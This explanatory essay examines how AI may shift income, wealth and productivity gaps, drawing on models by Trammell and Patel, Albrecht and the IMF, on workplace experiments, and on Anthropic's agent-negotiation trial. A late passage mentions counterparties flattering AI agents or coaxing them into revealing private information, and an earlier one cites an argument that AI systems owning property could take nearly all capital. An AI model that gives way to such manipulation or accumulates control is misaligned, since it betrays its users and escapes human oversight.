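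Trammell and Patel estimate the effect on inequality by starting from Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. But the poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, and a cheap house gains little from automation because it isn't used to make computers, robots or energy. Company shares should gain more, and the coefficient for share ownership is probably well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest an income coefficient of perhaps 0.95, even if everyone saves at the same rate and earns the same return. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

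They expect the same thing to happen between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment made their underused workers more productive. But a company whose factory needs no workers has no reason to build it where wages are low. Countries with oil or minerals could still catch up a little, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

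The essay gives no date for any of this. It cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median estimate for full automation was just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. The researchers answered in 2023, before much of the recent progress, so many might now give earlier dates.

### How far the capital share could rise

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but points out that a rising share need not reach 100 percent. Savers pay for a new machine only if its return covers the value it loses each year plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 percent. Once the return falls below this minimum, they stop adding capital. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, the labour share can approach zero only if the return stays above the minimum forever, however much capital there is.

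In an example with invented numbers, σ is 2, the capital share is one third, and capital earns 12 percent a year before wear and tear. As capital per worker grows, the return falls towards 4 percent but never below it. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, capital must earn 8 percent to justify further investment. Capital per worker then grows fourfold and stops, with the capital share at 50 percent. But if better technology doubled what any given amount of capital and labour could produce, every return would double, and the lower limit would rise to 8 percent. With any further improvement, capital per worker would never stop growing.

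Albrecht doubts this outcome mainly because fast progress also raises the hurdle, by making last year's equipment obsolete. He suggests AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year, which gives a hurdle of 33 percent. In the example, technology would then have to become more than eight times as productive before capital could grow without limit.

The 30 percent figure is reasonable for AI chips, but buildings and power lines last much longer. Obsolescence also benefits savers. An old chip loses value partly because new chips do more for the same money, so each dollar saved buys more computing power.

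Albrecht's argument makes a labour share of zero look unlikely in the near future, but it doesn't rule out a large fall. He describes a scenario in which the capital share reaches 60 or even 70 percent and then settles. People who live on their wages would then find it much harder to catch up with owners, even though their work would still be worth something.

### Work that still needs people

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why it would matter who owns the robots if they can give everyone all the food, clothing and services they want. This is a good response to fears of poverty, but it doesn't address entrenchment, because Dev's family in the village of five could live in great comfort and still have no chance of overtaking Ana's.

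Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines this capable under human control and today's property laws. The blogger thezvi gives this objection much more weight in *Dos Capital*, arguing that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows only if people remain the main owners of capital, can still make sensible decisions about it when machines outthink them, and keep their property rights on any scale. If AI systems could own property, they might end up with nearly all of it, and today's richest families would then lose out along with everyone else.

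Thompson also objects that as the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 percent in 1810 to about 1 percent two centuries later, entirely new kinds of work appeared that paid better. And he expects people to keep wanting other people as artists, podcasters or partners, however good the robots get.

In a related process that economists call the Baumol effect, machines make most things cheap, so spending shifts to whatever still needs people, and wages there rise. Suppose households spend 90 percent of their budget on things machines can make and 10 percent on care by people, and machine output then grows tenfold while the amount of care stays the same. The formula for income shares also applies to spending, with σ now measuring how readily buyers accept more goods in place of care. Care's share of spending rises to 53 percent if σ is 0.5, but falls to about 3 percent if σ is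 2. A few tasks that only people can do could therefore hold up the labour share of the whole economy, if buyers don't readily accept machine-made goods instead.

Trammell and Patel accept that the labour share could even rise while people remain a bottleneck. But they don't think the rise would last, because the more a scarce human service costs, the more a company can earn by offering a machine-made alternative. This argument is convincing for bookkeeping but much less so for football, where the crowd comes to watch people play. Still, work that audiences want people to do may not employ many of them. Thompson's favourite example is podcasting, where one host can serve millions of listeners.

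Once a machine can do a job, the cost of using the machine limits the wage. If an employer can get a year of bookkeeping from AI for 20,000 dollars, a person who does the same work will earn no more than that. If the price of computing falls to a tenth, so does the limit. If other uses keep computing expensive, the bookkeeper can keep earning 20,000 dollars, but pay will no longer rise with the economy's output. After output has grown tenfold, the same salary's share of it will have fallen to a tenth of what it was.

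### When wages and wealth move in opposite directions

AI may affect high earners more than low earners. Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) study this difference in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, using a survey of nearly 15,000 British households. Roughly 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI can perform many of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. High earners also own the most wealth and keep more of it in assets such as shares.

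The paper feeds these patterns into a model in which every occupation is a set of tasks, and technology increases the share of tasks that machines can do. Workers who lose tasks earn less, but higher productivity raises wages in general, and owners earn a higher return because demand for capital grows. The table shows the results. Changes in the Gini coefficients and the capital share are in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

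| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +0.2% |
| AI, replacing tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +0.2% |
| AI, also making some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +0.2% |
| AI, with firms choosing how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | −0.5% |

Earlier automation mainly took over the routine tasks of low-paid workers, so it widened both gaps. AI takes tasks from well-paid workers, which narrows the wage gap, but the richest gain more from their investments than they lose in pay. In the last row, firms adopt more AI because replacing expensive workers saves the most money. Output then grows by about 21 percent, but the average wage falls slightly.

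These figures depend on a guess about the size of the change. In the first two AI scenarios, Rockall and colleagues assume that AI will raise the capital share between 2014 and 2048 by as much as it rose between 1980 and 2014. In the last one, they assume instead that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80 percent, as the price of industrial robots did. Workers in the model can't change occupation or become unemployed, and no new kinds of job appear. The index of which jobs AI can affect dates from 2021, before AI chatbots came into wide use.

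The fall in wage inequality also depends on the model's assumptions, and it almost disappears if AI makes well-paid workers more valuable. Wealth inequality rises in every version of the model, but every version assumes that savers supply only a limited amount of extra capital, which keeps the return on capital high. In Albrecht's basic model, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed return, so existing owners would gain less.

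### What the American figures show

The American labour share fell to a record low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026) reports that the share was 55.3 percent at the start of 2025 and has dropped every quarter since. The series begins in 1947 and peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960, according to Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*.

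Part of the long decline in the labour share comes from how owners report their pay. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes research by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on tax law changes that encouraged many businesses to change their legal form. A doctor who owns her practice might once have paid herself a salary of 300,000 dollars. After the switch, she can take much of that money as profit, so the labour share falls even though her work and total income stay the same. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share since 2000 to such changes. Barr also said that measurement explains some of the decline, but that a clear downward trend remains after adjusting for it, Asianet Newsable reported.

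Economists disagree about what caused the rest of the decline. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2021) reviews research on technology, trade with China, the market power of large firms, weaker unions and changes in the workforce. Together, these studies explain the decline "many times over", so at least some of them must overstate the effect of the cause they examine. Anyone who attributes the latest fall to AI risks overstating its effect in the same way.

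The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. The labour share began to fall in 2001, two decades before AI chatbots. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the economy's surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Barr said at Yale that AI had displaced relatively few workers. The drop since early 2025 is harder to explain without AI, because the labour share has usually risen when unemployment was low and workers could bargain for more. AI may have contributed, but nobody has shown that it did.

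Whatever its cause, a lower labour share mostly benefits the very rich. Platypus Economics' *The Great Shift From Workers to Owners* cites US Treasury estimates that the top 1 percent of families receive about a tenth of labour income and over half of capital income. If ten percentage points of national income moved from workers to owners and nothing else changed, the top 1 percent's share of all income would rise by at least four points. The next 9 percent would gain almost nothing, because they receive roughly 30 percent of both kinds of income.

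### How a lead in wealth compounds

A higher capital share gives owners more income, but whether the same owners stay ahead depends on what they do with it. Suppose one family starts with $1 million and earns 7 percent a year, while another starts with $100,000 and earns 4 percent, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years the richer family has about $7.6 million and the poorer one about $324,000, so the ratio between their fortunes has grown from 10 to 1 to about 23 to 1. Small changes to these assumptions give very different results.

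| Case | Richer family after 30 years | Poorer family after 30 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns of 7 and 4 percent | 7.61 million | 0.32 million | 23 to 1 |
| Both earn 7 percent, but the poorer family spends half its return | 7.61 million | 0.28 million | 27 to 1 |
| Returns of 7 and 4 percent, and the poorer family saves 10,000 a year from wages | 7.61 million | 0.89 million | 9 to 1 |
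| Returns of 7 and 4 percent, and three heirs divide the richer family's fortune | 2.54 million each | 0.32 million | 8 to 1 |

In the third case, saving from wages stops the gap from growing, even though the poorer family earns a much lower return. If AI made that family's work nearly worthless, the family would be back in the first case, or worse off if it had to live on its savings.

Trammell and Patel cite research showing a well-established pattern: the rich save a larger share of their income. This holds all the way up the income distribution, so the cost of basic needs can't be the whole explanation. They argue that in an economy where nearly all income comes from capital, whoever keeps saving more than others will eventually be among the richest, whatever their reason for saving.

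Merely expecting such an economy could change how people save. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that know AI will one day replace all human labour, and that their wealth at that point will determine how much AI labour they control. Each household's share depends on its wealth raised to a power, λ, much as a player's chance of winning Tullock's contest depends on spending raised to the power r. A household with ten times the wealth of another gets ten times as much AI labour if λ = 1, and a hundred times as much if λ = 2.

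Households in the model therefore race to save. At λ = 1, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without the race. Because all households save more, none gains on the others, and they all consume less. In reality, many families have nothing left to save, so a race like this would probably widen the gap between them and families who can save. The model also assumes that everyone shares the expectations of people who follow AI closely, which most households don't.

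Large investors can also earn better returns. An adviser who costs 100,000 dollars a year takes 10 percent of a 1 million dollar fortune but only 0.01 percent of a 1 billion dollar fortune. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. AI could narrow this difference by making good advice cheap, but some investors would still not be allowed to make certain investments.

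Many fast-growing companies, including AI start-ups, stay private for years, when mainly founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They link this to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that firms prefer to keep secret. A wealthy fund can pay experts to examine such a company before investing, but small savers can't, so they offer less for its shares.

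The 19 percent figure covers closely held companies outside finance, so it includes many ordinary family businesses as well as AI firms. Small investors can also own part of private AI companies indirectly, as Microsoft's shareholders do with OpenAI. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that AI may make private companies easier to value or help small savers pool their money, but they doubt that the difference in returns will disappear.

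### Heirs and lost fortunes

A fortune can compound across generations only if the family keeps it. A family that loses its fortune today can recover because its children can earn wages. Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, children's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much wealth their parents had per child and what share of it they passed on. Skills and education would no longer make much difference, and it would be almost impossible for a family that spent its fortune to earn another.

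Trammell and Patel expect rich families to respond by restricting their heirs' access to the money, for example with trusts that pay out slowly. Families would also have to take the right amount of risk. If an investment gains 80 percent one year and loses 50 percent the next, its average yearly return is 15 percent, but someone who puts in everything ends up with only 90 cents for each dollar. Someone who puts in 37.5 percent of their money each year and keeps the rest in cash ends up with about $1.06. This second strategy follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel show that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who invest roughly this way will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. A rich family that takes too much or too little risk would gradually lose its share of wealth to them.

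How long fortunes last can matter more than the return they earn. Rockall and colleagues give every household in their model a 4.5 percent chance each year of losing all its assets. At that rate, only about a quarter of fortunes last 30 years. The total wealth of a group of families earning 7 percent would grow by only about 2 percent a year, because so many of them would lose everything. The 4.5 percent rate is a technical assumption, not an observation, and stands in for things like outdated technology and imperfect inheritance. But any forecast of entrenchment depends strongly on the rate of loss. If AI helps families avoid bad investments, careless heirs and lawsuits, it could entrench their lead even without raising their returns.

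### Whether newcomers can still rise

People without money have often risen because money is a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX. Blue Origin was better funded for most of its history, but SpaceX still far surpassed it. Rich investors often can't tell who is brilliant, and brilliant people may refuse to work for them at any price, so an investor will pay a great deal for part of a company whose only asset is a few gifted founders.

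AI could remove these obstacles. A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it can afford to run, and the copies won't leave to start a rival firm. An investor who now needs founders could launch a hundred companies run by AI and keep the best. Investors could then buy results directly, and talented people would have much less to offer in exchange for a share of the profits. Trammell and Patel likewise expect new companies to stop creating new rich families once the entrepreneurs are machines that someone owns.

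So far, though, AI companies still need people, and their success is creating new fortunes. When the founders and employees who profit were not already rich, this changes who is at the top. But founders usually have to sell part of their company to pay for its growth. In the village of five, Eva went from 8 to 108 and overtook Ana because she kept her whole company, worth 100. If she had sold 60 percent of it to Ana early on, for a sum small enough to ignore here, Ana would have 100 and Eva 48, so Ana would still be ahead even though Eva was six times as rich as before.

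The companies that develop AI may also capture less of the gain than people expect. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods the trains carried, rather than to railway engineers or owners. Much of the gain from AI could likewise go to its users, or to those who own what AI needs, such as land with a good power supply.

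Copying talent could help newcomers as well. A founder without rich backers may soon be able to rent the same AI engineer that a billionaire uses. One copy is enough for a problem that can be fully solved, such as building a reliable hotel booking system. But in a race to find a better drug, the billionaire can run a thousand copies, and the founder's chances depend on how much the extra 999 help the billionaire.

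## Who gains when AI does the solvable parts

A founder who can explain what a hotel booking system should do, and notice when it goes wrong, can build one with a single rented AI engineer. A founder who lacks those skills can't, so people may benefit differently from the same tool even when they aren't competing. AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers when it supplies a good standard answer that only the strong could have found alone. It widens the gap when weaker workers lack the skill to choose the problem, judge the answer or act on it. Experiments have found both effects.

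### A floor or a multiplier

The table shows how different kinds of AI assistant would change the gap between two hypothetical customer-support agents, one who resolves 2 problems an hour and one who resolves 4.

| What the assistant does | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Brings everyone up to at least 3 | 3 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Adds 1 for everyone | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
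| Adds 50 percent for everyone | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Adds 50 percent, but only for the stronger agent | 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 4 |

In each of the three middle rows, the weaker agent improves from 2 to 3, but the gap shrinks in one row, stays the same in another and grows in the third. Evidence that AI helps weak workers therefore doesn't by itself show that it helps them catch up.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that current AI mostly sets a floor under the quality of work, because the quality of its output doesn't depend on the user's ability. This claim covers only single tasks. A job combines many tasks, some of which AI does badly, so a good worker's ability to recognise the tool's limits may matter more than before.

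### Evidence that the weakest gain most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study in favour of the floor. It follows 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business-software company. The company gave some agents an AI assistant earlier than others, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant, built on OpenAI's outdated GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

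On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. When technical faults interrupted the suggestions, agents still did better than before they had the assistant, so they had learned something from it.

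The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so the company was in effect copying what its best employees knew and giving it to the others. The best employees gained the least. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best agents start following its suggestions and contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems.

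*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, where 5,940 fairly new agents handled about 2.6 million chats over four weeks in early 2024. Access to the assistant raised customers' ratings, given on a scale from 1 to 5, by 0.8 points for the fifth of agents who had scored lowest beforehand, and lowered them by almost 0.3 points for the fifth who had scored highest. The best agents used the assistant least, but when they did use it, they spent more time away in other chats and left customers waiting longer. The ranking of the five groups stayed the same.

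The trial also measured whether customers came back with the same problem within three days, and on average the assistant made no difference. Ni and colleagues explain that company rules fixed what agents could offer, and the assistant didn't change them. Weaker agents became quicker and more pleasant to deal with, but their customers were no more likely to get the problem solved.

Both companies had hired people for the same job, so their agents were probably more alike than the population as a whole. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of people. In late 2025 they asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model. The researchers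 compared people who had completed more than half of a degree with people who had completed less or never started one.

Without AI, the more educated group led by 0.55 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores are spread), which puts its average member ahead of roughly 70 percent of the less educated group. With AI, the lead fell to 0.14. Everyone then answered further questions without help. The less educated group kept a small part of its gain, but among people who had used AI, the gap between the groups widened to 0.20.

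This is strong evidence that AI can substitute for schooling on a task that anyone can understand from the documents provided. Most jobs also require knowledge that isn't in the documents. Even on this task, the more educated group used the assistant somewhat better, for example by writing more detailed instructions.

### When users have to choose

Running a small business is harder to reduce to one answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stands. Half could ask an AI adviser anything through WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and usually replied with three to five suggestions. The other half received business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

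The researchers found no clear effect on average profits and revenues. But with the adviser, entrepreneurs whose businesses had already been outperforming most others did about 15 percent better, while the rest did about 8 percent worse. If one business earned 100 and another 50, these changes would bring them to 115 and 46, raising the ratio from 2 to 2.5. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10 percent. The evidence for the loss is stronger than for the gain, which could still be due to chance.

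Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, around two dozen suggestions each, but used it differently. Weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising, which lowers profits unless enough new customers come. Stronger ones picked suggestions that suited their business, such as using another source of power during blackouts or, for an internet café owner, renting out gaming accessories.

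The trial tested one adviser built on a model that is now more than three years old. An AI system that first asked about the business, then recommended one change instead of five, might supply some of the judgment that the weaker entrepreneurs lacked. Nobody has repeated the trial with such a system, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the adviser rather than the entrepreneurs.

Data from newer tools still show an advantage for people who know their subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic, which sells the tool, had an AI model read each session and rate how much the user knew about the task. Anthropic then looked for proof of success, such as software that passed its tests. Novices had a verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared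 with 28 to 33 percent for users with intermediate or greater expertise. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

Expertise here means knowing the subject, whether or not the user can program. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a program must follow counts as an expert. People outside software jobs had a verified success in 26 percent of sessions, compared with 30 percent for those in software jobs. So users of the tool have much less need for one scarce skill, programming, but still benefit from another, knowledge of the subject, and basic competence in the subject provides most of that benefit.

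These figures measure how often people succeed with the tool, not how much they gain from having it, though people often take them to mean that experts gain more from AI. A novice who succeeds 15 percent of the time may have had no chance without Claude Code, while an expert might have finished the work anyway. The same AI model also judged both expertise and success, and it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value to reduce such distortions, but it could not see whether anyone used the finished software.

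A comparison of experienced and new Claude users also favours those with a head start. PPC Land reports that experienced users succeed 10 percent more and that the gap is widening. But many casual users had just signed up after an advertising campaign, so the gap can widen because the newcomers are different, even if no individual falls behind.

Aidan Toner-Rodgers's study of materials scientists isn't usable as evidence because MIT, his university, disowned it in 2025. People still cite it for the view that AI helps the best workers most.

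AI narrowed performance gaps in the call centres but not among the Kenyan businesses. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which reviews both kinds of result, suggests that gaps narrow when AI brings expertise that weaker users lack or does work it is reliably good at, and widen when users must decide what to accept. The last point needs qualifying, because the support agents could also reject any suggestion. At Alibaba, agents with the assistant used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. But an agent only had to judge a suggested reply to one customer, whereas the Kenyan entrepreneurs had a long list in which some suggestions would help their business and others would harm it.

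People can learn part of this judgment. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised trial in education, found that gains depended on skill in getting, filtering and checking useful output from AI, not on grades or prior knowledge. Brief training and a structured way of working reduced the differences between users without lowering the average. If that holds elsewhere, this skill is easier to spread than a university education.

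### When a public service does the choosing

Schools and health services can also judge AI output for the people they serve. *Verified, not generated* studies a university course with study materials that AI produced and experts checked. Students using such materials don't need to know enough to spot the mistakes themselves. An expert's check costs the same whether 20 students read the materials or 20,000, while a private tutor charges each family by the hour. Simply giving students a chatbot is riskier. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which the same paper cites, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and they learned less.

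AI health advice can do a lot for people who have no one to ask, even if it is worse than a doctor's. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 parents in a rural district can phone a doctor when a child has a fever, and the other 80 have no one to ask. Parents who phone a doctor make the right decision about going to hospital 95 percent of the time, and the others do so 60 percent of the time. The health service then opens a free telephone line on which AI gives advice that leads to the right decision 85 percent of the time. The 20 parents keep calling their doctor. Of the other 80, 20 more now decide correctly, and the gap between the groups falls from 35 percentage points to 10.

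The line narrows the gap even though its advice is worse than the doctor's, and no family loses when another gains. However, it makes only the advice cheap, not the transport or the hospital bed, so if the hospital is a day's journey away, some parents will know they should go and still be unable to. If that is true of half of the 20, the benefit is half as large.

Some of the 80 parents who get wrong answers would have decided correctly by themselves and may now follow bad advice. A service that improves the average outcome can still harm some users, as the Kenyan adviser apparently did, so it needs testing with the people who will use it, not only on medical exam questions.

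### Who uses AI

All these benefits depend on people using the tools, and better-off people use them more. The first three rows of the table come from *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026), which cites US Census data for the first two and a poll of American and British workers for the third. The last row comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a February 2026 survey of American adults.

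| Comparison | Measure | More advantaged or younger group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | Used AI in the last two months | 77% (150,000 dollars or more) | 42% (under 25,000 dollars) |
| Education | Used AI in the last two months | 75% (bachelor's degree) | 33% (no high school diploma) |
| Earnings | Use AI daily | over 60% (high earners) | 16% (lower earners) |
| Age | Use ChatGPT | 57% (under 50) | 28% (50 and over) |

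The Census figures may already be out of date. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI*, the Census Bureau published its first household data on AI in April 2026, but the data cover June 2025.

Whether cheaper access would close these gaps depends on why people don't use AI, a question the Phoenix Center, an American research institute, also raises. Subsidies could help if the problem is cost, but would do little if it is education. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults never use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users cite lack of interest as a major reason, while fewer than a third cite not knowing how. But cost wasn't among the five possible reasons the survey offered. Lack of interest may also be sensible for someone whose work involves lifting patients or laying bricks.

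AI can narrow the gap between more and less educated people in an experiment but widen it in practice if the less educated use it less. In Argentina, everyone in the treatment group had the assistant, and it raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. If only 33 percent of the less educated and 75 percent of the more educated used it, the average gains would be about 0.41 and 0.63. The gap between the groups would then grow from 0.55 to about 0.76, even though AI helps less educated users more. This calculation is crude because it applies American rates of use to an Argentine experiment, and the two sources define education differently. On these numbers, AI narrows the gap only if the less educated are at least two thirds as likely as the more educated to use it.

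Using AI also doesn't guarantee a benefit. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, cited in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), found that workers thought chatbots saved them about 2.8 percent of their working hours, or roughly an hour a week. That is far below the gains in the call centres. The tools have improved since then, but workers who choose when to use a general chatbot may still gain less than those whose employer has built an assistant for their exact task.

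### Firms and countries

*The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (Brynjolfsson and Unger, 2023) describes two possible futures. In one, only the largest firms use AI intensively, and they grow even larger. In the other, freely available models let small businesses use technology they could never have paid for. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among larger and more productive firms, but Brookings finds that use of the new tools is remarkably similar across firms of different sizes. This makes sense, since anyone can subscribe to a chatbot without hiring engineers, and it supports the more hopeful view.

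But a large firm can do more with its subscription. The software company in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had thousands of agents and a record of which conversations went well, so its assistant could learn from the best. A shop with three employees has no such record and gets general advice, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs did. Firms that use AI at equal rates can therefore benefit unequally, even without limits on who may use the most capable models. Size isn't the only factor, though. Among firms that were actively introducing AI, the average rate of use ranged from about 6 to 75 percent, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design*.

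The experiments offer only hints about which countries gain, because each compares people who work for the same firm or live in the same country. AI improved the English of support agents, especially those outside the United States, which should help workers in poorer countries sell their services abroad. The Kenyan trial shows that AI can be distributed cheaply, since nearly 90 percent of Kenyans use WhatsApp and the adviser needed no other equipment. It also shows that cheap distribution isn't enough, because about half of the people the adviser reached seem to have been worse off for it, even though personal business advice is hard to get in Kenya.

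### What happens to young workers

Young people may not benefit even if AI helps beginners most. Suppose a new support agent resolves 2 problems an hour and an experienced one 3, and AI raises the new agent to 2.6 but does nothing for the experienced one. The experienced agent used to be worth 50 percent more to the employer than the new one and is now worth only about 15 percent more, which favours hiring beginners. But a company that needs to resolve 260 problems an hour with new agents alone now needs 100 of them instead of 130, unless cheaper support leads more customers to ask for help. If the software can soon resolve the problems without an agent, it may replace the beginners first.

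Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not say which effect is stronger, because they had no data on total hiring. They found that fewer agents quit once they had the assistant, mainly because more of the newer ones stayed. However, Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers by Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in which experienced developers became more productive and those early in their careers benefited little, if at all.

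The greater danger may be that fewer people get the chance to become experienced. Claude Code works best for people with at least a working knowledge of their subject, and many people gain that knowledge in junior jobs. An employer who gives the junior work to AI saves a salary now, but the resulting shortage of experienced workers comes later and partly affects other employers. Young people whose parents can pay for further study, or support them while they work for little, would have another way to gain that knowledge.

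Losing a job also does more harm to people without savings. Sam Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, says workers in the jobs most exposed to AI usually have more education, a wider range of skills and more savings than others, as reported in North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). This is more reassuring about an experienced accountant than about a 24-year-old in the same office, since young households own far less than older ones.

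### From performance to pay and wealth

A customer support agent who resolves 30 percent more problems doesn't necessarily earn 30 percent more. The employer may keep the gain as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, and the Argentine participants worked for gift cards worth up to about 18 dollars. The Kenyan trial comes closest to measuring income, because entrepreneurs keep their own profits. It is also the one study here in which those already ahead widened their lead.

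AI can also hurt workers who keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) describes research by economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which found that AI is hurting American workers through smaller pay rises, not layoffs. Counts of jobs lost to AI leave out these workers, even if their salaries barely rise for years.

For people who own shares, higher profits can make up for lost pay. Fortune also reports calculations by the bank Morgan Stanley that the top 20 percent of American earners own shares worth about six times their yearly wages. If AI cut their wages by 1 percent, a 4 percent rise in the value of their shares would compensate them. That result fits the assumption that a household can spend about 4 percent of its investments each year. The bottom 40 percent own shares worth only about one year's wages, so on the same assumption they would need a rise of about 26 percent.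 Even if AI made a secretary nearly as productive as a manager, the manager's family could still end up further ahead if it owns more shares.

None of these experiments followed participants long enough to see what they saved. The Argentine task took 21 minutes on average, and researchers surveyed the Kenyan entrepreneurs for two months. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its agents the day after its trial ended, which left no comparison group for later pay or savings.

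## What happens when AI acts for rivals

Unlike a support agent and a customer, the two sides in a negotiation, a lawsuit or a competition for a job want different results, and both can rent AI. AI's effect on existing wealth and power then depends on whether the side with more money can buy better AI and win more often.

Companies already sell AI agents that deal with other people on their users' behalf. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) mentions Pine AI, which phones companies to dispute its users' bills, and 11x.ai, which makes calls for sales staff. The person at the other end may flatter such an agent, invent a deadline or coax it into revealing private information. An agent that gives in can cost its user money.

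### A market where agents did the haggling

The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment the company ran among its staff in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude, its AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

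Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Employees carried out its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four. Because Anthropic assigned the models randomly and used the same people and belongings in every market, it could separate the model's effect from the user's.

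| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | 2.68 dollars more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | 2.45 dollars less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average item sold for about 20 dollars, so the better model was worth 12 or 13 percent of the price to a buyer or seller. In one case, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for 65 dollars when Opus acted for the seller and 38 dollars when Haiku did.

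When a seller gets a higher price, the extra money comes from the buyer. It is harder to tell whether the extra deals came at someone else's expense. An Opus agent that closed two more deals may have found matches that nobody else would have found, which benefits both parties, or it may have reached a buyer before a colleague's weaker agent did.

Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. This gap is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, so much of it is probably due to differences in the goods the two types of pairs traded.

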